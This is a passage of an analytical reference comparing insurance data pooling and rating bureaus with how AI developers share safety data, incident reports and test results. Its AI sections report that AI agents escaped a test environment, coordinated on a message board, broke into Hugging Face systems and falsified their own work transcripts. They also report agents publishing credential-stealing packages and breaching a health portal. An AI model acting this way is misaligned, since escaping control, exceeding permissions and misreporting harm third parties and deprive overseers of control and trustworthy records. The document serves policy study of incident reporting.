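The FTC's Bureau of Economics published the work, which grew out of a doctoral dissertation. ISO supplied data and Hunter commented on it, so both sides of the debate had some input.

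### Evidence about the market as a whole

Most other studies are about the broader question of whether insurance is competitive. Thompson cited work from the late 1980s by the economist Scott Harrington, who found vigorous competition and no evidence that advisory rates had increased prices or profits. Thompson did not describe Harrington's method or say who had paid for the work. ISO was still moving from advisory rates to loss costs at the time, so Harrington's finding cannot be a result of the later reforms.

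For workers' compensation, Danzon cited a 1991 dissertation by Ann Carroll at the University of Pennsylvania, where Danzon taught. Carroll found no evidence that rating bureaus raised prices or profits above competitive levels. But Carroll had no direct data on how much of the market charged bureau rates, so the study could not test the bureaus' effect very precisely.

*The Assault on the McCarran-Ferguson Act and the Politics of Insurance* (Powell, 2007) uses profits and the number of companies as evidence. Property and casualty insurers averaged a return on equity of less than 8 percent between 1996 and 2006, compared with 16 percent for commercial banks and almost 14 percent for a group of industries. An average of more than eight companies a year entered each state's home insurance market. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, which opposed repeal of the exemption, published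 the paper.

Low profits are weaker evidence of fair prices than they may seem. Danzon pointed out that insurers could agree on high prices and then spend the extra money competing for customers in other ways, such as better service. Their profits would look normal even though customers were paying too much. Powell's study period also included the very costly hurricanes of 2004 and 2005.

New companies kept entering the market, which is better evidence. If existing insurers charged far too much, a new one could undercut them. But for the same reason, any attempt to fix prices might fail, with or without ISO's rules. The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* likewise attributes competition to market structure and ease of entry. The institute's *Antitrust Insurance Should McCarran Act Be Repealed* attributes the move away from strict price approval mainly to the growth of insurers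 such as Allstate that sold directly to customers.

ISO itself reported that the lines of insurance where its customers had the largest market share were also the least concentrated. Thompson presented this as a sign that ISO's data helped competition. That may be true, but the cause could also run the other way, because a line with many small insurers has more companies that need to buy pooled data.

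Critics and defenders disagree about what price differences between insurers mean. Hunter noted that the same driver in Philadelphia could pay $2,500 at one insurer and as much as $12,493 at another, and argued that prices in a competitive market would be much closer together. Danzon treated such differences as evidence against a cartel. Large differences make a uniform fixed price unlikely, but customers may still pay too much if they find it hard to compare policies.

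Whether the insurance industry is competitive and whether it should have an antitrust exemption are separate questions. According to Thompson, the Justice Department was among the agencies that found the industry competitively structured in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet Hunter noted that in 1977 the Department favored regulation without the exemption.

### Where Hunter's $45 billion came from

Hunter derived the estimate of at least 10 percent savings from data on insurers' expenses. For each major line of insurance, the Consumer Federation of America compared the industry's average spending on claims handling, sales and administration with that of one large, efficient insurer. It then calculated how much customers would save if the average fell to that insurer's level.

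If insurers spend an average of 38 cents of each premium dollar on these expenses and the efficient insurer spends 26 cents, the calculation would show a possible saving of 12 cents, or 12 percent of the premium. Hunter equated 10 percent with about $45 billion, which implies total premiums of roughly $450 billion a year.

This calculation estimates how much less insurers might spend if they were all efficient, but not how much of that saving would come from repeal. Hunter reasoned that stronger competition would force expensive insurers to cut costs or lose customers. That may be true, but the calculation does not test it. It also assumes that states would regulate insurers better at the same time, so any savings could not all be attributed to repeal.

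Some of the difference in expenses may also reflect a difference in service. An insurer that sells through local agents pays commissions that a direct seller may avoid, but some customers want an agent's help, so the whole commission shouldn't be counted as waste.

By 2006, ISO had also stopped including general expenses and profit in its figures. The multipliers it filed for insurers could still help expensive insurers keep their prices up, but Hunter did not estimate how many insurers chose similar multipliers or how much this added to premiums.

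The figure is therefore better evidence of inefficiency than of collusion. The Consumer Federation was campaigning for repeal, and the groups behind several of the opposing studies had an interest in keeping the exemption. Danzon predicted that repeal would raise costs but gave no comparable estimate of the amount.

### Why the bans on joint trending did not settle the matter

California and New Jersey temporarily banned joint forecasts in the late 1980s and 1990s, but state officials told GAO that too much else was affecting the markets to judge the bans' effects. Without those other influences, it would have suggested that the market could manage without joint forecasts if prices had stayed the same and small insurers had survived.

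California's Proposition 103 cut back the state's antitrust exemption, but it also required prior approval of rates and repealed laws that prevented agents from competing and customers from forming buying groups.

Hunter reported that the average car insurance premium in California rose by 9.8 percent between 1989 and 2003, from $747.97 to $821.11, while the national average rose by 48.7 percent. Hunter called the removal of the antitrust exemption a key element in this success, but tighter control of rates could explain some or all of the difference. California insurers also earned a higher return on equity from car insurance than the national average in the decade to 2004, so their profits are not evidence that the reforms lowered prices.

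Powell used California to argue the opposite. In 2006, insurers that collected less than $5 million a year in California had under 1 percent of the state's home insurance market, while insurers of the same size had 37 percent of South Dakota's. Powell linked California's low share to its narrower exemption.

That comparison has problems too. An insurer with $5 million in premiums has a much smaller share of a large market like California's than of a small one like South Dakota's. The ban had also ended by 2005, so the 2006 figure does not show what happened under it.

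California's regulators also considered new rules for advisory organizations' manuals in 1996. ISO hired Lawrence Sullivan, an antitrust scholar, to assess the evidence. He concluded that sharing loss costs would not harm competition, and that most insurers would be driven out of the market if each had to spend anything close to what ISO spent. Thompson later cited this to the Senate in support of the exemption. But Sullivan was working for ISO, and he assumed, as Thompson did when comparing costs, that insurers would have to repeat most of ISO's work. New Jersey's ban applied only to personal car insurance, so it could not show what a ban would do in lines with much less data, such as general liability for coal mines.

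A better test would compare insurance lines in the same state that had similar customers and price rules but differed in whether joint trending was allowed. Researchers could track premiums, forecast errors and the number of small insurers before and after the ban. Even so, the test might understate the ban's effect, because insurers could still look at ISO's forecasts for neighboring states.

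## What safety data do AI developers share now?

Six of the largest AI developers tell each other about dangerous capabilities and attacks on their models, but they are not known to pool incident records as insurers pool claims records. Under incident reporting laws, developers report to governments, and other developers do not routinely see those reports. The public learns about incidents mostly from companies' announcements and from outsiders who notice them.

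### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has tried to block.
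- Threats: attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, including who might be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The list does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

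The agreement lets members use the information only for certain purposes, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats or designing safety evaluations. This limit matters most for information about dangerous capabilities. If a developer warns the others that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, it also reveals roughly how advanced the model is. The others may use the warning to strengthen their defenses, but not to decide when to release a competing product. The brief does not explain how anyone would detect a breach.

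By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged safety protocols, collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. It planned to let other developers join on a trial basis.

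The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements in safety but gives no figures. Its public accounts leave out the text of the contract, the legal protections the members negotiated and the number of reports each member has contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member shares something every week or nothing at all.

Some members have also used the Forum for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts at distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. For example, a competitor might put millions of questions to Claude and train its model on the answers. The report relied on unnamed sources.

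Stopping distillation may help safety if the copies lack the original model's safeguards. But it also protects the three companies from cheaper competitors, so sharing information about distillation is harder to describe as purely a safety exchange than sharing a warning about a jailbreak.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their cross-testing in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) published its results on August 27 and described the exercise as a pilot. It tested Anthropic's Claude models in four areas, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*:

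- instruction hierarchy, or whether a model sticks to its higher-priority instructions when a user's request conflicts with them
- jailbreaking
- hallucinations, or false answers that a model makes up
- scheming, or whether a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal.

The Claude models generally did well on instruction hierarchy. In the hallucination tests, they often declined to answer when they were unsure, which made them less likely to give false answers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks. These included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

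Example – How to score a refusal

Two developers could not combine their results if they scored refusals differently. Suppose two models each face 100 hard questions. The first answers 30 and gets 6 wrong, and the second answers 90 and gets 27 wrong. Their error rates are 6 and 27 percent of all questions, but 20 and 30 percent of the questions they answered. The second model also gives 63 correct answers, compared with only 24 from the first.

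The exercise let each company see how its models performed on tests it had not designed. But it covered only public models, so neither company had to reveal anything about an unreleased product. Each company also used its own tests, so the results do not form a common dataset.

This kind of testing depends on access that a competitor can withdraw. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

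### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part.

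The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

Some agents also falsified the transcripts of their own work. Insurers do not have this problem with their claims records. A developer that relied on transcripts to count incidents could miss some, even if it intended to report them all.

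OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and notified the European Union's AI Office. Competitors could read the public accounts, but no law required anyone to tell them what had gone wrong. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

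Information about two other incidents spread more slowly. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

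### Reports to governments

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" |
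| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services. Urgent cases go to an appropriate authority, such as the police | The state, which is setting up a new office in its Department of Financial Services |
| Do other developers see the reports? | The law does not require routine sharing | No, only anonymized totals once a year | The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

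#### The European Union

The AI Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit any of them. Only harm to property comes close, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

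The European Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, has a similar rule. OpenAI has signed the code, but neither document is binding.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally, so GPT-5.6 Sol's role gave OpenAI a clearer reason to report the break-in. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that the Act would require a developer to report the next incident.

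#### California

SB 53 took effect in 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
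- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.

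*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that state officials did not think the Hugging Face break-in met the law's threshold for reporting. A developer also might not have to report a foreign government's theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt.

When SB 53 requires an incident report, the developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is less information than an insurer records about a single hardware store. SB 53 gives the state no specific power to order a technical investigation, and developers may choose whether to update a report when they learn more.

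The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Insurers receive similar combined figures. But if there are only one or two reportable AI incidents a year, they will be hard to anonymize and readers will learn little from the totals.

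Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Other developers do not see these summaries either.

The law may soon become broader. OpenAI asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked officials how to extend the definition to losses of control like the recent ones. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

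#### New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It brings some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report it requires has the same four items as California's, IRMI explains, so the two states' records should be fairly easy to compare.

CIO Dive reported that New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, so a developer could owe New York a report twelve days before it owes one to California. The earlier report may be less reliable because the developer will have had less time to find the cause.

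New York's new AI office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's insurers and has long experience collecting data from competing companies. Under the law, however, AI reports are for oversight, and no data pool is set up. Illinois has also enacted a law on powerful AI models that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

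### Should developers have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses and early warning signs. It argues that a broad legal definition would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret a vague definition in different ways. It also warns that companies would share less if telling competitors about a problem meant they had to report it to a regulator.

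The GovAI brief instead recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends testing safe harbors for developers who report early and candidly. The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in keeping them voluntary. But the Forum's concern about vague definitions is reasonable, since insurers, too, can combine their records only if they classify claims the same way.

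To reduce the problem, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that California require reports of specific events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would also report near misses and other events they considered important.

Under the same proposal, California could send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability. If one developer reported that its agents had escaped through a flaw in common testing software, the state could warn every other developer that uses the software without naming the first one, and the competitors would not have to contact each other.

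### What the public learns

Developers publish some evaluation results when they release a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Some results could be dangerous to publish in full, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier approach to sharing evaluation results on biological risks, which distinguishes what the public should see from what should go to a narrower audience.

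Companies choose how to disclose most incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The model's task was to make up example tasks for random web pages and perform them. The website marked the tip as spam, and the tip never reached the police, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no sign that they had compromised any.

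Outsiders found other cases. The research lab Transluce identified failed attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on May 28 and June 9, and told the Canadian government on September 28. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff.

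An outsider can usually see only the attack, while the developer has the agent's instructions and logs, which another developer would need to prevent the same failure. Outside reports also make double counting likely. If OpenAI, Hugging Face and a newspaper each describe the same break-in, a database that isn't checked for duplicates could record it three times.

#### Public databases

The Partnership on AI established the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems already in use. The database does not track near misses or vulnerabilities, so a dangerous failure that a developer catches during testing would normally be missing.

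There is also no agreed definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, while other systems count only actual harm. A developer with 5 harmful events and 95 near misses in a year would have 100 incidents under the first definition and 5 under the second.

Insurers want better records because they need to estimate the risk of the AI systems they cover. In July 2026, Trout and coauthors proposed a shared AI incident database. Insurance claims would be a useful source for such a database, but they would leave out most near misses because policyholders file claims only for losses.

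### What developers pool, publish and keep to themselves

The data falls into three groups:

- Pooled: Forum members share vulnerabilities, jailbreaks, information about threats and some knowledge of dangerous capabilities. Developers outside the Forum do not have access to this exchange.
- Published: Anyone can read the incidents that developers choose to disclose, the summaries of their risk assessments and the results of the 2025 cross-testing. These come in different formats and do not add up to a common record.
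- Kept inside one company: Developers keep most of their detailed logs, near misses and tests of unreleased models. Regulators receive a small part of this in confidence.

It is hard to know how much safety data companies withhold, partly because they disclose different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on how Google DeepMind reports serious incidents, while OpenAI described formal response plans and thresholds for escalating a problem.

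Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, since the larger one covers more than one company and may include many duplicates and harmless events. But if there were 20,000 incidents and only 1 in 100 proved serious, there would be 200 serious cases, about ten times the number OpenAI had published.

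## How far does the insurance comparison hold for AI?

Each part of an insurance data pool has a rough counterpart in AI safety. AI developers could use pooled records to learn what goes wrong and why, but would find it harder than insurers do to forecast from them.

### The counterparts

The table is this reference's own analysis. Antitrust risk generally increases from top to bottom.

| Insurance | AI counterpart | Main difference |
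|---|---|---|
| Past losses | Past incidents and near misses | Losses have a dollar amount. Incidents have no common unit |
| Standard policy forms | A common incident taxonomy | Customers buy the policy itself. A taxonomy only sorts records |
| Loss development | An adjustment for incidents discovered late | Insurers have many years of reporting patterns to work from |
| Trending | A shared forecast of future risk | A new model can change the risk overnight |
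| An advisory rate | A recommended release threshold, such as a maximum failure rate in a test | A rate affects what customers pay. A threshold affects whether they can buy the product at all |
| Enforced adherence to a bureau's prices | A binding coordinated delay | The delay restricts output instead of fixing a price |

GAO's experts drew the legal line at trending, which means projecting past losses forward. For AI, that line would separate counting incidents, including those reported late, from forecasting them. GAO also raised the possibility that a dominant forecasting body could make insurance prices less accurate. If AI developers all relied on one forecast and it was too low, they would all take too few precautions.

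Late discovery is already a problem. Transluce told the Canadian government in September 2026 about attempted hacks from May and June. Suppose a pool has recorded 40 July incidents by the end of the month. If its counts for earlier months typically grew by half over the following three months, it should expect the July count to reach about 60.

To make this adjustment, the pool needs to know when each incident happened and when somebody noticed it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's reporting template asks for both dates but does not formally define them. The pattern also depends on how hard people look for incidents. If developers search their old logs after a scandal, the counts for earlier months will jump, and the next adjustment will be too large.

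### What pooling adds when nothing goes wrong

Serious incidents are rare, so a developer may run a test thousands of times and see none. That does not mean the true rate is zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no incident in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which for large n is very close to 3 divided by n:

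Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under a statistical approximation called the rule of three, no incident in 10,000 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.03 percent on the incident rate. If five developers each do 10,000 runs and none sees an incident, their 50,000 pooled runs lower the bound to about 0.006 percent. For a system that handles a million tasks a day, the bound falls from about 300 incidents a day to about 60.

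Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an estimate of a model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. Five such results, if independent, would reduce it to about 21 percent.

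Pooling still cannot settle questions about the rarest failures. Kaur assumes that 100,000 runs is the most anyone can do. If all of those runs pass without a failure, the result still cannot halve the odds of the higher of the two failure rates when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Ten developers pooling 100,000 runs each could lower that threshold to about 1 in 720,000, which may still be too high for a catastrophic failure.

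Sharing better tests may help more than sharing more results. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the jailbreak collections that Frontier Model Forum members exchange separate safe models from unsafe ones this well, they could be more useful than a large table of test scores.

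### Are the runs independent and comparable?

The bound of 0.006 percent is valid only if the runs are independent and comparable. If the 50,000 runs consist of 500 prompts with 100 nearly identical variations of each, they may provide little more information than 500 independent runs. The bound would then be about 0.6 percent, much weaker than the bound one developer could get from 10,000 independent runs.

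*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows the effect in real data. It re-ran coding agents' solutions under restricted conditions, and none lost its original verdict. The solutions most relevant to the question came from 25 tasks. For these, the upper bound on lost verdicts was 4.95 percent of solutions if the solutions were independent, and 11.29 percent of tasks if only the tasks were independent.

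Models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

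*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement between models can change drastically with the choice of models, questions and baseline for independence. Wrong answers on a benchmark also differ from safety incidents. Still, a pool should not treat data from five companies as five independent tests.

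A bureau for AI could try to measure the overlap between models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared text from 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Models whose answers differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks, though the relationship was modest.

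Comparability is a separate problem, because the pooled bound applies to the average of the models tested.

Example – A clean pool with one unsafe model

Suppose five developers each do 10,000 runs. Four of their models never fail, and the fifth fails in 0.02 percent of runs. The fifth model has about a 14 percent chance of showing no failures in its 10,000 runs. The pooled data would then give an upper bound of 0.006 percent on the failure rate. This bound is correct for the average rate, 0.004 percent, but the fifth model's rate is more than three times the bound.

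Safety results also depend on how developers ask and score the questions. Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, even when the questions were otherwise identical. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the change does not mean that the models became safer or less safe. If developers pooled results from both formats, they could mistake a difference in testing for a difference in risk.

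OpenAI warned of another bias in its 2025 exchange with Anthropic. One test used prompts that people had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI reused them on Claude. Such a test is good at finding weaknesses in the models it was built on but may miss weaknesses in others. A pool would get fairer results if each developer contributed prompts and ran everyone else's too.

### Incidents lack a common unit

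Insurers can add up claims as different as a burned warehouse and a broken leg because each has a dollar amount. AI incidents such as a false police tip, a stolen password and dangerous advice about a virus have no obvious common unit. If a data pool counts every incident equally, its total will mostly reflect the common, trivial ones.

It is unclear even how to count AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so one pool might record one incident while another records 700. Insurers have the same difficulty, but their contracts can specify when related losses count as one event.

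A count of incidents also needs a measure of exposure, like the insured car-year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents therefore roughly quadrupled over the two years, but incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent.

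The paper describes the data as too noisy for strong conclusions. A pool could do better with developers' own usage figures, but sharing them would show competitors how well each product is selling.

### Safety data ages quickly

ISO usually needs several years of data to estimate losses for one class of business, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from its tests of Anthropic's models and its own, but the tests did not cover GPT-5, which it had already launched.

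Trout and colleagues say that AI data "depreciates in months rather than years". They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, and longer tasks give them more opportunities to cause harm.

If a pool discards old results, it loses much of the benefit of pooling. If only 10,000 of its 50,000 clean runs used models still on sale, the upper bound for those models goes back up to 0.03 percent.

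A developer can also change a model without renaming it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it about a week later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A pool would have to record the date of each test and the model version tested to distinguish the two versions of GPT-4o.

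The categories also become outdated. According to Sidhu and colleagues, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Updating the categories solves this but makes it harder to compare new records with old ones.

### One flaw can affect many customers

An insurer's pooled average is reliable partly because most fires and accidents are independent. AI failures can be linked, because the same flaw can affect all customers of a model. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments.

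Example – The same average with a different risk

Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI agents, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about 100 businesses will have one in a typical year. But if all the businesses use one model and fail only when it has a hidden flaw, an average of 99 years out of 100 will have no failures, and the other will have 10,000. The long-run average is the same, but there is a 90 percent chance that ten years of pooled records would show no failures.

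Real deployments fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that each company offers several families of models, and that most businesses building on them keep a backup from another supplier. A backup helps if a model stops working, but less if the model keeps running and produces wrong answers that look plausible, because nobody knows to switch.

Insurers cannot price hurricane coverage from an average of recent claims, so they use catastrophe models. They would need something similar for AI, and much of it does not exist yet. For now, AI insurers mostly limit their exposure with exclusions and low policy limits.

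Correlated failures make pooled averages less reliable, but they also give developers more reason to share warnings. If one developer finds a flaw that several models share and reports it, the others can fix it before it affects their customers.

### What a test result can reveal

Competitors can learn little about what an insurer will sell next from its record of last year's warehouse fires, but a test of an unreleased AI model can reveal what the model can do and roughly when it will come out. Suppose a developer normally finishes its biology tests six weeks before a release. If it adds a new biology result to the shared pool on March 1, competitors can expect a new model in mid-April, even if they cannot see the score.

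The pool could wait until the model is public before it shares the result, but the data would lose value in the meantime, because a warning about a dangerous capability is most useful before release. Delay is less of a problem for insurers, because a six-month-old claims record is still useful.

Trout and colleagues argue that much AI incident data is less sensitive than cybersecurity data, because knowing how often a model makes things up doesn't help attackers or identify anyone. That is reasonable for simple error rates but less convincing for a log that shows how an agent escaped its test environment, since an attacker might be able to copy the method.

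### Why few contributors defeat anonymity

Removing names protects developers only if enough of them contribute. If only two contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, just as two insurers could.

When a pool of three developers publishes its total incident count, no developer can work out another's count alone, but any two can find the third's by combining their own. Suppose the total for a quarter is 24 incidents. If two of the developers reported 12 and 7, they can subtract 19 from 24 and learn that the third reported 5. In a pool of any size, all but one of the contributors can combine their figures to find the last one's.

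Some totals reveal a lot even if nobody colludes:

- If the total is zero, everyone knows that every developer reported zero.
- If the total is 24 and one developer reported 22, it knows that no other developer reported more than 2.
- If a new member joins and the total for the same quarter rises from 24 to 31, the newcomer reported 7.

ISO had about 1,400 members in the 1980s, while the Frontier Model Forum has six. If the Forum adopted the five-company minimum that British motor insurers accepted for sharing prices, it could not publish an average for a test that only four members run. It could wait for more results, but the first four might be out of date by then.

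Trout and colleagues call anonymizing incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem" and cite NASA's aviation safety reporting system. But there are many more potential reporters in aviation than there are leading AI developers. The database Trout and colleagues propose would also include businesses that use AI agents, so contributors would be harder to identify than in a pool of six developers.

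Details can also identify a company. A report that hundreds of agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models can identify OpenAI without naming it. The pool could leave out the target and the number of agents, but those details might help other developers judge whether they face the same risk.

### Do causes last longer than models?

The strongest argument against an insurance-style pool is that AI changes too fast. Trout and colleagues think actuarial models that rely on past losses will always lag behind the technology. A forecast based on last year's agents could be badly wrong about this year's, no matter how many developers contributed data.

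They favor pooling anyway, because records can help people prevent failures as well as price them. Their main precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists analyzed confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate among patients fell by about 90 percent, to roughly 1 in 100,000, although other medical advances may explain some of the improvement.

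The comparison depends on whether AI failures have causes that last. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers build an agent, such as flawed training data.
- Contextual factors come from the agent's task and surroundings, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors happen when the agent misunderstands information or makes a bad decision.

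Many contextual causes do not depend on a particular model. If an agent can delete a database it only needs to read, replacing the model does not remove the excessive permission. A lesson about permissions could remain useful after the model in the original incident has been replaced, while a flaw in that model's training data may be much less relevant to its successor.

The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found also provide some support for this view. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, one developer's failure is more likely to be relevant to other developers. But agreement between models at one time does not show that the next generation will fail in the same way.

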